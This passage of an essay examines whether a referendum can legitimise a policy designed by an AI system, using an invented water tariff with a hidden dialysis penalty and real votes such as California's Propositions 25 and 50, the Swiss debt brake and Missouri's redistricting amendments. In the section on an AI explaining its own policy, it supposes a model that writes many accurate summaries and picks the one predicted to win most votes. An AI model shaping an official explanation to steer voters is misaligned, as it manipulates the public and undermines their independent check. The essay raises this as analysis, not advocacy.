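Californians in 1988 could reason that whatever the insurers wanted was probably expensive for drivers. Residents cannot reason this way about the search that designed the tariff, because it neither owns a water company nor buys water from one, and it has no history of supporting one group over another. Some people may find this reassuring, since a designer with no interests has no motive to cheat them.

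But people set the search's goal and picked the winning tariff, and their interests are the ones that matter. A ballot that names the company, its contract and the score gives voters a cue similar to the insurers' position. If the ballot names only "an advanced AI system," voters lose the most useful cue and may not notice.

Other groups can still give voters cues, as the trial lawyers and Nader did. Their endorsements were informative partly because their staff could read the measures. For version 3, a patients' association without access to the model may know no more about it than its members do, so voters would learn very little from its support.

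Lupia's outside forces can help here too. A fine can deter the company that runs an AI system, though not the system itself, so the city could penalize false statements about what the model will charge. It could also pay an independent tester to check them. Costly effort, however, becomes less useful as a signal. When the utilities spent almost 30 million dollars to fight Proposition 7, voters learned how much the measure mattered to the utilities, but a company with a language model can produce a thousand pages of supporting arguments for almost nothing.

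### When the same AI explains its own policy

If the AI that designed the tariff is a language model, the council might also ask it to explain the tariff. The system already has the data and the full price table, and it can answer detailed questions at any hour. For version 1, residents can check much of what it writes against the table.

Voters who relied on the designing system's own explanation would lose an independent check. If the system classifies dialysis as a leak, it will probably repeat the mistake by explaining that the penalty encourages people to fix leaks. An independent explainer is useful only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 100 tariffs have a serious hidden flaw. An independent explainer that finds 60 percent of these flaws would miss 4. If the designer's own explanation reveals only 10 percent of them, 9 would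 go unnoticed.

The explanation may also be designed to win support rather than to inform voters. A system that can predict votes can write twenty accurate summaries of the tariff and choose the one it expects to win the most support. Every sentence might pass the test in the Massachusetts case, and readers would still get the impression the council wanted. Human campaigns do this too, but voters know they are campaigns. An official explanation carries more weight because people expect it to be neutral.

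It is hard to keep the job of designing the tariff separate from the job of explaining it. The council could hire a different company for each and give opponents their own explainer with the same access to the model. But residents will also ask the chatbots on their phones. A few companies make most of these, so a resident's chatbot may be the same model that drafted the tariff, or one trained on much the same text. A resident who uses it to check the council's explanation could then get the same mistake in different words and take it for a second opinion.

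## Formulas and algorithms that went to a popular vote

As of early December 2026, no popular vote is known to have adopted a policy designed by an AI system. The Porto Alegre ordinance comes close, but a council passed it. Kazakhstan's voters approved a constitution that AI had some part in preparing, though nobody has explained what the AI did. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes OpenAI's proposed California initiative on safety controls for companion chatbots, but there is no evidence that an AI designed it.

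A real case may exist that no one has noticed. Sponsors rarely have to disclose how they drafted a measure, and Porto Alegre's councillors learned of ChatGPT's role only because Rosário told them. A council that bought its tariff from a consultant might not know whether the consultant used AI.

Voters have, however, decided on several measures that relied on a formula, a scoring tool or mapping software. These measures show how much of a technical rule gets onto a ballot and what can happen to the rest after the vote. People designed all of these formulas and tools, so the votes can't show how voters treat a rule that nobody can justify.

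| Vote | Who designed the rule | What the measure contained | Result | Nearest tariff version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, Proposition 25 (2020) | Legislators, relying on outside researchers' scoring tools | A duty to use risk scores, without the scoring | 56% no | 3, with some of 4 |
| Switzerland, debt brake (2001) | The federal government | A principle for limiting spending, without the formula | 85% yes | 3, but with a public formula |
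| Missouri, Amendment 1 (2018) | A reform campaign, using two scholars' measure | The formula, but no map | 62% yes, largely undone in 2020 | Between 1 and 3 |
| California, Proposition 50 (2025) | A consultant with mapping software | A finished map | 64% yes | Between 1 and 2 |

### Proposition 25 and the risk scores

In 2018 California's legislature passed SB 10 to abolish cash bail, the money people put up to get out of jail before trial. Those who can't afford the full amount usually pay a bail agent a nonrefundable fee of up to 10 percent. The industry collected about $560 million in these fees in 2018, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 25* (2020), the official analysis for voters.

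Under the new law, most people arrested for misdemeanors would have been released within 12 hours. Most others would have received a score for their risk of committing a new crime or missing a court date. Court staff would generally have released low-risk people and kept high-risk people in jail until their first hearing. Each court would have made its own rules for those in between.

A lawyer filed the request for a veto referendum on August 29, 2018, the day after the governor signed the law. According to Lagos in *Californians Vote No on Replacing Cash Bail, Reject Proposition 25*, the bail industry gathered enough signatures to put the law on hold until the vote.

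The law's text, attached to the California Attorney General's *Request for Title and Summary for Proposed Referendum* (2018), required each court to choose a scoring tool from a list kept by the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts. Legislators did not write the scoring. Most of these tools are short checklists. The best known, the Public Safety Assessment, gives up to seven points for the risk of missing court. A pending charge, a past conviction, and a missed court date more than two years ago each add one point. A single missed date in the last two years adds two points, and two or more add four.

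A nurse could do this sum by hand, so "opaque algorithm" is a poor description of the tool. A separate California law, SB 36, also requires agencies to publish each tool's items, scoring and weights, according to the bill text on LegiScan. But a voter who read all of SB 10 would not have learned which tool the local court would pick or what score would keep a person in jail. SB 10 defined high risk only as a "significant" level of risk and low risk as a "minimal" one. Suppose 30 of every 100 people with a certain score would miss court or commit a new crime if released. If a court called this group high risk, 70 of every 100 people it held would have done neither. SB 10 left the courts to decide whether that is acceptable, which is the same kind of judgment as setting the water tariff's 40 liters.

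Voters also had to choose between conflicting accounts of who would be in charge. In the official arguments, printed in the California Secretary of State's *Prop 25*, opponents called the system "computer-based profiling," and supporters replied, "Computer algorithms don't make the decisions, judges do." The law's text doesn't fully support either side. Before the first hearing, staff would have had to release most people with a low-risk score without asking a judge, and no one, including a judge, could have released a person with a high-risk score. At the hearing, a judge would have decided, and would generally have had to release people.

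### Whether Californians voted on the algorithm

EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) reports that 56 percent of voters opposed the measure. They did so for conflicting reasons, so the result is not a clear case of an electorate rejecting government by algorithm.

The bail industry wanted to keep the old system because its survival was at stake, and many sheriffs wanted to keep it because they thought bail made people come back to court. Human Rights Watch wanted to end cash bail but still urged a no vote. Its *Californians Vote for Criminal Legal System Reform* (2020) objects to "racially biased algorithms," but also to giving judges "nearly unlimited discretion" to jail people before trial. Other opponents warned in the official ballot argument that courts would need extra hearings to overrule the computer. Opponents thus disagreed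 about whether the measure would give judges too much freedom or too little.

Civil rights organizations disagreed about the measure. The state branch of the NAACP signed the argument against it. The American Civil Liberties Union's Southern California branch opposed it too, while its northern counterparts stayed neutral, according to Local News Matters. Some of the racial effects that worried people did not come from scoring. PPIC, a California research institute, calculated that African Americans would be 12 percentage points more likely than others to be held for an assessment, because the law required one for everybody booked for a felony and police disproportionately arrest African Americans for felonies. Anyone could have found that problem by reading the printed text, just as the nurse could have found the dialysis problem in version 1 of the tariff.

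The overall effect was harder to foresee. California Policy Lab's *Prop 25 Would Lead to More People Being Released Before Their Arraignments* (2020) gives its forecast in the title. Human Rights Watch (2020) predicted that the law would probably put more people in jail before trial. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected smaller jail populations but warned that the numbers depended on how courts applied the law.

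Supporters blamed the defeat on a year of controversy over risk algorithms, but also on the split among civil rights groups, the measure's place at the bottom of a long ballot and confusing wording. The measure's official title described a "system based on public safety and flight risk" and did not mention risk scores.

The no vote kept bail but did not stop the use of risk scores, which makes it even harder to read as a verdict on algorithms. The referendum could only block SB 10, not forbid risk tools, which most courts and counties already used, according to the official analysis. The Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026) counted all 58 of the state's trial courts as using them, in a program on which the state spends $70 million a year. Thirty-seven counties had chosen or were moving to the Public Safety Assessment, partly because it requires no interviews.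 Between July 2024 and June 2025, agencies produced 191,381 risk reports, and about 82,000 people got out of jail on bail, not counting Los Angeles.

Gerald Kowalczyk's case involved both. In January 2021, two months after the vote, Kowalczyk, who was homeless, used a credit card he had found to buy a $7 cheeseburger. The Marshall Project's *Did the California Supreme Court Just Remake the State's Bail System?* (2026) reports that he had more than 60 prior convictions and scored in the highest risk category. A judge set bail at $75,000, which he couldn't pay, and then refused bail altogether. He spent six months in jail. In April 2026 the California Supreme Court used his case to rule that most people charged with crimes have a right to release before trial, and that judges may not defeat this right by setting bail a defendant can't afford. It is uncertain whether practice will change, because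 UCLA researchers found no evidence that a similar 2021 ruling had reduced bail amounts or the number of people in jail before trial.

SB 10's ballot text was closest to version 3 of the tariff, since it required a score without printing the scoring method. It also partly resembled version 4, because a court could later switch to another tool on the list. Several counties in the state's pilot program did switch, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*. But each of these tools could be read and checked, and most voters who disliked them could find out what they were rejecting. So Proposition 25 is weak evidence of how people would vote on a model that even its operators can't explain.

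### The Swiss debt brake

Nineteen years earlier, Swiss voters had approved a more mathematical rule, the debt brake, which limits what the federal government may spend each year. It lets the government run a deficit in a recession and requires a surplus in a boom, so that the budget balances over the economic cycle. On December 2, 2001, 1,472,259 people voted for it and 265,090 against, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 2. Dezember 2001* (2002). Every canton approved it. Turnout was 37.8 percent, so the 85 percent who voted for it made up 31 percent of registered voters.

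The ceiling comes from a short formula, which *The Swiss Debt Brake* (2013) sets out:

spending ceiling = expected revenue × (trend output ÷ actual output)

Output means what the whole economy produces in a year, and trend output is an estimate of what it would produce in a normal year. The budget also has to use a forecast of actual output. Suppose the government expects revenue of 60 billion francs. If output is 3 percent below trend, the spending ceiling is 60 × (100 ÷ 97), or about 61.9 billion, which allows a deficit of 1.9 billion. If output is 2 percent above trend, the ceiling is 60 × (100 ÷ 102), or about 58.8 billion, and the government has to run a surplus of 1.2 billion.

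None of this was in the constitutional text people voted on. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Bundesbeschluss über eine Schuldenbremse* (2002) says the ceiling depends on estimated revenue, taking the economic situation into account, and leaves the details to ordinary law. It does not define a trend or a method for finding one.

That estimate matters a great deal. If officials put trend output 1 percent higher, the government in the example can spend another 600 million francs. Swiss officials estimate the trend with a version of the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard method for smoothing economic data. The basic filter chooses the trend that makes the following sum as small as possible:

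(squared gaps between output and trend) + λ × (squared changes in the trend's growth)

The number λ sets how smooth the trend must be. If λ is zero, the trend follows actual output, the fraction in the ceiling formula is always one, and the government can never run a deficit in a recession. If λ is very large, the trend is almost a straight line and the government can run much bigger deficits in a recession. Economists often use 100 for yearly data, mainly by convention. A voter who favored "taking the economic situation into account" was therefore letting officials decide how much.

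Dubach (2010), in *Souverän will dauerhaftes Gleichgewicht der Bundesfinanzen*, reports that the Social Democrats, the Greens and the trade unions objected to replacing political decisions with a mathematical formula. They also complained that the rule was one-sided because it would block extra spending but still allow tax cuts. About two-thirds of the Social Democrats' sympathizers voted yes anyway. The campaign had begun while the government was negotiating a rescue worth billions for the airline Swissair, which may have made a limit on spending more attractive.

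So voters heard the technocracy objection in plain terms, from large parties, and rejected it by more than five to one. This is a better precedent for the council than Proposition 25, but the debt brake had safeguards that version 3 of the tariff lacks. The constitutional text states the aim, a lasting balance between spending and revenue, which citizens understand much better than a filter. This is close to Christiano's division of labor, in which citizens choose the ends and experts work out the means. Anyone with the data can also repeat the calculation and argue with the officials about λ. And if an emergency requires more spending, a majority of all members in both chambers of parliament can raise the ceiling. These elected members have to defend the decision, whereas nobody in version 3 has the job of overriding the model.

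The details have changed since the vote. The standard filter follows the most recent data too closely, so officials modified it. The constitution requires the government to make up for overspending in later years but sets no deadline. After the Covid-19 pandemic, parliament gave the government until 2035 to work off the extra debt, instead of the usual six years. Neither change went to a popular vote. They resemble the retraining in version 4, except that the officials and politicians who made them could explain what they had changed and why.

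The brake first applied to the 2003 budget. Federal debt fell from about 130 billion francs in 2005 to about 97 billion in 2019. Economic growth and low interest rates also contributed to the fall, but a rule with this record has some claim to output legitimacy as well.

### Missouri writes a formula into its constitution

Missouri's voters went further than the Swiss and put the formula itself into their constitution. In 2018 they approved Amendment 1 with 62 percent of the vote. It addressed gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favor one party. The amendment gave the job of drawing state legislative districts to a new official, a nonpartisan demographer, and required the map to pass a numerical test of fairness to the two main parties.

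The test counts wasted votes, which are votes for a losing candidate and votes for a winner beyond the half needed to win. A party that gerrymanders successfully makes the other side waste more votes. The political scientist Eric McGhee and the law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos had developed this into a measure called the efficiency gap, the difference between the parties' wasted votes divided by all votes cast.

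Take five districts with 100 voters each. Party A wins three of them 55 to 45, and party B wins the other two 80 to 20.

| Districts | Votes for A | Votes for B | Wasted by A | Wasted by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three won by A, each | 55 | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| Two won by B, each | 20 | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 205 | 295 | 55 | 195 |

The difference is 140 votes out of 500, or 28 percent, in A's favor. Party A has won three of the five seats with 41 percent of the vote.

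Amendment 1 required this gap to be "as close to zero as practicable." Few voters can have noticed that this neutral-sounding rule favors giving the larger party more than its proportional share of seats. Suppose a new map gives B three of the five seats, or 60 percent, which nearly matches its 59 percent of the votes. B now wastes 145 votes and A wastes 105, so there is still a gap of 8 percent in A's favor. To reach zero, B would need 68 percent of the seats. When turnout is equal across districts, a zero gap requires a party's seat share to be two percentage points above one half for each point its vote share is above one half. There are arguments for such a bonus, which winning parties often get under this kind of electoral system. But someone who thinks fairness means proportional representation would reject it, and voters could not learn of it from the word "wasted."

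The full definition was public, and anyone comfortable with arithmetic could have worked all of this out in an afternoon. But the ballot showed voters only a summary, which mentioned a change to the "process and criteria" for drawing districts alongside popular ethics reforms, including a limit on lobbyists' gifts to legislators. Nobody could see the map, because the demographer would not draw it until after the 2020 census.

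That map was never drawn, because the legislature put Amendment 3 on the November 2020 ballot and 51 percent of voters approved it. The amendment abolished the demographer's post and gave the work to bipartisan commissions appointed by the governor. It kept the wasted-vote formula but moved it down the list of criteria and allowed a gap of up to 15 percent. In the example, the map with a gap of 28 percent would still fail, but the commissions would not have to look for the smallest possible gap.

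The repeal measure also combined several changes. The first item in its ballot summary was a total ban on lobbyists' gifts, which the 2018 amendment had already limited to five dollars. The second cut the contribution limit for state senate candidates from $2,500 to $2,400. Redistricting came third, in wording that courts had rewritten after finding the legislature's version unfair. The repeal passed with 51 percent of the vote, so the appeal of the first two changes, though small, could easily have decided the result. The two votes therefore don't establish that Missourians supported the formula and then changed their minds. Missourians still support direct democracy, which they made a fundamental right in the state constitution in November 2026, according to *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States* (Sabino, 2026).

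Amendment 1 falls between versions 1 and 3 of the tariff. Its test was as readable as the price table, but the result did not exist on the day of the vote. Unlike version 3, the amendment named the person who would do the work and set a limit that anyone could check afterward. A city could use the same design for an AI by writing a cap on bill increases into the ballot text. If an AI had drawn Missouri's map under this amendment, the test would have been just as easy to check. The case can't show whether such a limit works in practice, because the 2018 version was removed before anyone used it.

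### Proposition 50 and the finished map

Californians voted on a finished congressional map in 2025. Texas had redrawn its congressional districts that summer to win up to five more seats for Republicans, and California's Democrats wanted to win as many back. An independent citizens' commission normally draws California's districts, so replacing its map required a constitutional amendment, which voters had to approve. On November 4, about 64 percent voted yes.

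Paul Mitchell, a redistricting consultant working with the Democrats, had drawn the new map. In this kind of work, the drafter decides which neighborhoods to move between districts, and mapping software immediately shows how the populations and past election results change. For the district boundaries, the amendment referred to another bill, which defined them in long lists of census areas that hardly anyone could read. But the state printed maps in its voter guide, and people could look up their address online. When the guide labeled one district with the wrong number, the state mailed corrections to millions of voters. Officials could find and correct the mistake because they had a finished map to compare the guide with.

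Voters also knew the map's purpose, since both campaigns described it as an attempt to help Democrats win seats. In Lupia's terms, this was an excellent cue, because voters could decide whether they wanted that outcome without studying the boundaries. They knew less about why a particular boundary ran along one street and not the next. Mitchell presumably knew the reasons, but nobody was required to publish them.

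Those reasons soon mattered in court, where California Republicans and the US Justice Department argued that Mitchell had drawn at least one district by race, which the US Constitution generally forbids. Mitchell declined to answer many questions, claiming the confidentiality that protects legislators' work. In January 2026 a three-judge federal panel let the map stand, two to one. The majority gave most weight to the voters' intent, which it found was partisan, while the dissenting judge looked at the mapmaker's intent. The US Supreme Court refused to block the map in February, which cleared it for that year's elections.

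The judges disagreed about premise 2 of the council's argument, that a rule's authority depends on who adopted it and not on who drafted it. The majority's approach suits the council, because if the voters' purpose is what counts, the dialysis penalty is part of a plan to save water, whatever the search was doing. But a drafter can use an acceptable overall purpose to get an unacceptable detail past voters who look only at that purpose. Under the dissent's approach, judges avoid this problem by examining what the drafter was trying to do. That would be hard with the search in version 2, which had no intentions to examine.

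The count also led to a dispute. Chad Bianco, the sheriff of Riverside County, had his deputies seize more than 650,000 ballots from the election. In September 2026 the California Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful and ordered him to return them, according to CBS News' *California sheriff unlawfully seized over 650,000 ballots and must return them* (2026). People can recount ballots by hand, but to settle a dispute over what a pricing model did last March, the city would need to have kept the model and its data.

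Of these cases, Proposition 50 came closest to a vote on a finished design by someone other than the lawmakers. It falls between versions 1 and 2 because voters could see the whole map and the general reason for it, but not the reasons for its details. The map applies only through the 2030 election, after which the commission draws a new one, so voters who regretted their choice would not need to win another referendum to get rid of it. The vote supports the view that people will adopt an outsider's technical work if they can see the result and want what it is meant to achieve. It provides little evidence about trust in machines, because voters were choosing between two parties and knew which one the map would help.

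All four measures came from designers who had reasons for their choices, which is why version 2 is so hard to defend. Redistricting could easily produce the first measure that didn't. Computers can already generate thousands of lawful maps, and a legislature could ask an AI system for the one most likely to win five seats, then put it on the ballot. Voters would see just as much as they saw in 2025. But if the residents of some town asked why the new boundary cut it in half, the people who ran the search could tell them only that this map had the highest score, whereas Mitchell could have told them the reason, even if he preferred not to.

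## Whether people accept rules made this way

About 36 percent of those who voted on Proposition 50 opposed its map, but its districts apply to them too. Vote totals don't show whether they think the result binds them. Political scientists call a losing side's willingness to accept a result "losers' consent," and van der Eijk and Rose consider it one of democracy's requirements. Losers may well be disappointed, but they should still recognize the result because the other side had more support.

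In the invented city, 82,800 people voted against the water tariff. If most of them accept it, the water company can collect its bills without much trouble. If they don't, the city can expect unpaid bills, lawsuits and a campaign for repeal.

### What researchers measure

Studies of perceived legitimacy usually rely on ratings. Depending on the study, people rate how fair the procedure was, whether they would accept and comply with the decision, or whether the government should carry it out. A resident could think the tariff vote was fair and still refuse to pay, so a few experiments also look at behavior, such as whether people pay a tax they could avoid.

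The answers help predict how stable a policy will be, because a city can't take every household to court. But they don't prove that the city has a right to set the prices, since people may accept a rule out of habit or fear.

### What a vote adds

Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam (2012), in *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs*, tested the effect of voting on 215 pupils in 12 high school classes in Gothenburg, Sweden. They gave each class about 15 dollars per pupil, which it could donate to charity or spend on itself. In half of the classes the pupils decided by secret ballot. In the other half the teacher decided, and the researchers told the pupils that the teacher had extra information about the options. Half of the classes in each group discussed the question first, usually for about 20 minutes. The pupils then rated the fairness of the decision-making from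 1 to 7, with these average results:

| | Discussion first | No discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils voted | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Teacher decided | 4.8 | 3.6 |

Without discussion, voting raised the rating by 2.4 points. Discussion made a difference only when the pupils had no vote. Pupils who voted felt that they had influenced the decision, which explained much of the effect, but they didn't think the decision was any better. The teacher's extra information evidently did not make up for the missing vote, which gives a council less reason to expect that residents will defer to a well-informed AI.

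In an earlier experiment, the same researchers let every class discuss the question. Pupils still considered a direct vote more legitimate than a decision by representatives or experts.

The effects are large, but each of the four groups in the table contained only three classes, so one unusual class could have changed the averages. A pupil in a class of 18 also has a realistic chance of casting the deciding vote, while a resident among 180,000 voters has almost none and may feel less influential.

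The way a decision is made affects people's willingness to accept it less than it affects how fair they think it is. Across 27 Swedish experiments, some in classrooms and others about imagined decisions such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, getting the outcome they wanted raised people's willingness to accept a decision about twice as much as the procedure did. In a further test, 1,001 Swedish adults read about a local decision on whether to ban begging. They were not clearly more willing to accept a decision made by referendum than one made by the council. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* also reports that people found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

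People may want a vote mainly because they expect to win it. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026), a legal scholar at Germany's Max Planck Society, describes a laboratory experiment on this that did not involve AI. Participants earned a fixed income from a tedious task and owed 30 percent of it in tax. By default, the tax would go to one of ten organizations, chosen at random, but participants could pay to switch to a system in which their votes counted. In one system the most popular organization got all the money, in another the top three each got some, and in a third each organization's share grew with its votes.

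Participants paid more for systems that gave them more influence and were more honest about their taxes under those systems. But most correctly believed that other people's choices of organizations would suit them too. Engel concludes that they wanted influence mainly to get the outcomes they preferred. The dialysis patients had no reason to expect a vote on water prices to produce the outcome they preferred.

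### Turnout, margins and losing

Arnesen (2019), in *How turnout, majority size and outcome affect whether citizens think the result of an EU referendum should be implemented*, describes a study in Norway about referendums on joining the European Union, in which the turnout, the size of the majority and the winning side varied. Depending on the combination, the share of people who thought the government should follow the result ranged from a quarter to nearly everyone. People on the losing side were much less likely to see a mandate at any level of turnout, and they needed a larger majority to be persuaded.

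*The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule* extends this research to 17,956 people in six European countries. Turnout and margin mattered again, and people found it harder to accept an unwanted change than an unwanted decision to keep things as they were. *Beyond the Ballot* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in seven countries, along with a worry about "false majorities," results that may not reflect what most of the public wants.

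The water tariff passed by a narrow majority on a low turnout, and many people didn't want the change, so its opponents may receive it poorly. But membership of the European Union is a much bigger issue than water prices, and people may be more relaxed about a tariff that the city can repeal.

These findings also show why acceptance can't make a rule binding. If it did, the tariff would bind only the residents who accept it, but a right to rule matters mainly for people who object. The council may have good reason to hold the vote again if turnout was low, but not because the losing side is disappointed.

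### What changes when an AI is involved

In an experiment published two years before ChatGPT came out, Starke and Lünich asked 572 people about European Union decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* reports that people thought the existing arrangement, politicians alone, gave citizens the most democratic input. They rated politicians with AI just as highly on the quality of the process and the results, but tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

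If residents think the same way, the council may lose little support over an AI's role in drafting version 1 of the tariff, and may lose a lot over version 3, in which the model sets prices by itself. But nobody in this experiment voted on what the AI proposed, and a referendum might make even version 3 look like a decision by people.

Engel notes that the first studies found "algorithm aversion," a tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, while newer ones find that attitudes to AI depend on the context and on how the system works. Aversion would matter a year after the vote, when the first dialysis bills reached the newspapers, because residents might forgive a councillor's mistake sooner than the same mistake by a model.

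Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied losers' consent directly. In their study, 181 online workers in the United States voted on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. They were told that an AI had written the proposals based on interviews with participants. After voting, they were all told that they had lost all three votes.

Some participants had first talked to an AI interviewer for about 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. After voting, some also saw a chart that arranged the interviewed participants by how strongly an AI predicted they would support the proposal. They could click on people in the chart to read about their experiences and hear recordings of them.

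Participants who saw the chart trusted the outcomes more, by about 0.7 standard deviations, which would place the average one above about three-quarters of those who hadn't seen it. They also said they understood the decisions better. The effect on their willingness to abide by the results was half as large and less certain, and their support for the policies barely changed.

The interview made people feel more heard but did not clearly increase their trust. It also seemed to reduce the chart's effect on trust from 0.7 standard deviations to about 0.2. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had been interviewed felt more invested and were more upset when they lost. If so, a city that consults residents at length and then overrules them may make those who lose angrier. The experiment can't show whether the AI label itself did any harm, because every participant saw it.

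### Short justifications or full access

The chart showed people why others disagreed with them. Officials can also give reasons, and people seem to care more about those than about watching the decision being made. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that people were more willing to accept how officials reached a decision affecting their daily lives if they learned the reasoning behind it. Letting people watch the whole process worked better than deciding behind closed doors and explaining carefully afterward only if the discussion they saw was close to a model of respectful, rational argument.

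This result supports an argument that governments should justify their AI systems to the public rather than make them fully transparent. Full transparency would mean making public the code, the training data and the meetings at which officials set the system's goals. Few residents could find what they needed in all this, and some would suspect that the published code was not the real code. Officials who knew everyone was watching might avoid basic questions for fear of looking stupid. Residents might also be disappointed to see how messy the work was. A short justification would give them the decision, the main reasons for it and the name of whoever is responsible, which is enough for most people to form an opinion and know where to complain.

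Some newer evidence supports this. Engel cites a 2026 study by Henning and Langenbach, who found that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer and can narrow the gap between human and AI decision-makers. In a survey experiment by Esaiasson, who also worked on the classroom study, politicians who listened and explained themselves gained more acceptance than those who only followed majority opinion. But people who had lost found it hard to believe that the politicians had listened.

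It is plausible that justifications make people more willing to accept a decision. But an invented justification might increase acceptance as much as a true one, and a chatbot could invent one for the 40 liters in version 2. Defenders of short justifications reply that having to explain a decision in public makes officials think harder before making it. That doesn't apply here, because a search produced the policy and officials would consider the reasons only afterward.

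The publicity argument requires reasons that citizens can assess, so somebody outside the council has to be able to check them. The objections to full transparency concern the general public, so they don't rule out giving auditors or researchers access. The city could send every household one page of reasons and give the patients' association full access to the model, so that the association could report that the page leaves out dialysis.

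### When acceptance depends on not knowing

In the Gothenburg classes, pupils who voted without any discussion thought the procedure just as fair as did pupils who had discussed the issue first. A hurried referendum on an unexplained tariff might therefore do as much for perceived legitimacy as a careful one, and a council that cared only about compliance could take advantage of this. The psychologist Robert MacCoun has warned that people's strong preference for fair procedures leaves them open to manipulation and exploitation.

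Fulay and colleagues staged the results they showed participants so that everyone would lose. They selected the people in each chart so that the group's average predicted support matched the announced result. A supporter of the higher minimum wage, for example, saw a group that mostly opposed it. This was a sensible way to study people on the losing side, but the chart increased trust in an outcome that no real majority had chosen. One participant who hadn't seen a chart more accurately called the process "rigged."

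Losers are probably hard to fool in this way, since they care more about the outcome than the procedure. Few dialysis patients will be content with an enormous bill because their neighbors voted for it. But the experiments count people as winners if the decision matches their stated preference, and an opaque policy can harm people who voted for it. In version 3, a dialysis patient who voted yes to save the reservoirs counts as a winner, and may think the tariff perfectly legitimate until the penalty appears on a bill. Most other yes voters will never get such a bill, so they may never have a reason to reconsider.

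Acceptance can also fade when a vague mandate becomes a specific policy. After Britain's vote to leave the European Union, Hobolt (2020) found that neither side thought any of the available policies adequately respected the vote. Repeated defeats may do more lasting damage. *Effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* argues that people who lose several votes in a row start to doubt that the process is fair, whether or not it is, and then lose faith in the political system. A small group with unusual water needs could lose every time the city votes on prices.

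A defender of the vote can answer that people accept most laws without understanding them, and that a resident who keeps paying after learning about the dialysis penalty isn't necessarily deceived. This resident may think, "I would vote no today, but the tariff binds me until we repeal it," which is the attitude proceduralists hope for. A resident who instead thinks the penalty must be all right because a majority approved it is treating the vote as evidence about a clause that hardly any voter had considered.

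The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that if people accept a justification for someone's power only because that same power led them to accept it, their acceptance does not support the justification. The tariff would fail this test if residents accepted it only because the council controlled all the information about it. It would be more likely to pass if opponents had run the model and published the dialysis results before the vote, and most residents still accepted the outcome.

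### An experiment with both a vote and an AI

None of the experiments described here varies both the vote and the designer. The Gothenburg pupils voted on a question that people had written, Starke and Lünich's respondents did not vote, and everyone in the study by Fulay and colleagues voted on proposals labeled as an AI's work. The players in Koster and colleagues' sharing game voted for or against an AI's rule without knowing that an AI had designed it.

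To find out whether a vote makes an AI's policy more acceptable, researchers would need four groups. Each group would get the same water tariff, but with a different account of who designed it and who adopted it. These ratings of its fairness, on a scale from 1 to 7, are invented:

| | The council adopts it | Voters adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers designed it | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| An AI designed it | 3.0 | 5.2 |

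Here the vote raises the rating of the engineers' tariff by 1.5 points and that of the AI's tariff by 2.2. The AI's tariff gains 0.7 points more, which reduces its disadvantage from 1.0 to 0.3. If the rating in the last cell were 4.5, the vote would raise both ratings equally and the AI's disadvantage would stay at 1.0.

An experiment like this needs about 3,100 participants to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 points between the two gains, if ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Detecting an overall effect of voting of the same size takes about 800. If participants hold real votes in groups, as the pupils did, the number of groups matters too.

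The engineers' tariff must also come with as much explanation as the AI's. Otherwise people might rate the AI's tariff lower because it isn't explained, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that people object to a machine having designed it. A larger version of the experiment could give half of each group a printed price table and the other half a model that sets the prices.

Besides asking about fairness, the researchers should ask people whether they would accept the tariff and comply with it, then compare the answers by whether people got the result they wanted. They could also charge participants a small fee under the tariff, taken from money earned in the experiment, and see who avoids paying when evasion is easy. A few questions about the tariff's contents would show how much people had understood.

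The researchers should then tell everyone about the dialysis penalty and ask whether they would vote for the tariff now, and whether people should pay it until the city changes it. If people whose group adopted the tariff by a vote are more likely to say it should be paid, but no more likely to say they would vote for it, the vote has given them a reason to comply without changing their opinion of the tariff. If they are also more willing to vote for it again, the vote has probably made them more tolerant of the penalty itself.

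## Who answers for harm after the vote

A dialysis patient can think the vote was fair, keep paying the penalty, and still want someone to explain it, correct it and refund the money. The council replies that the people voted for the tariff. This is an excuse only if the vote released the council and the water company from a duty to answer for the harm, or gave that duty to someone else.

### Who has to explain, and to whom

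In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens calls the party that has to account for its conduct the actor, and the party that can question and sanction it the forum. An actor might be a minister or an agency, and a forum might be a parliament, a court or an auditor. The consequences for the actor range from bad publicity to criminal punishment.

Bovens distinguishes accountability, in which an actor answers for its conduct afterward, from participation, which happens before a decision takes effect. No dialysis bills existed yet on the day of the tariff vote, so voters could not have examined them.

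| Party | Who can question it | What it would have to explain | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | Courts, auditors, voters at the next election | Why it proposed this tariff and what it checked first | Court orders, losing office |
| Water company | The council, an ombudsman | Why it did not notice the bills | Fines, dismissals |
| AI developer | The water company, a court | What it tested, and on whom | Damages, a lost contract |
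| Residents' group, if it proposed the tariff | Journalists | Why it wanted the tariff | Usually none after the vote |
| Voters | Nobody | Nothing | None |

The council, the company and the developer are still responsible for harm after the referendum. The council commissioned the tariff, decided what to check and worded the question before anyone voted. Residents' approval of the tariff did not extend to the council's failure to ask a nurse about it.

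The vote makes the next council election a weaker check, because residents would be judging a decision that most of those who voted had supported, and the dialysis households are too few to change the result. *The Purpose and Limits of Electoral Accountability* (2023) raises a more general doubt about elections as a way of judging governments. Research suggests that voters either don't know how well their rulers have performed or know but don't vote on it. The patients can probably expect more from an auditor or a court.

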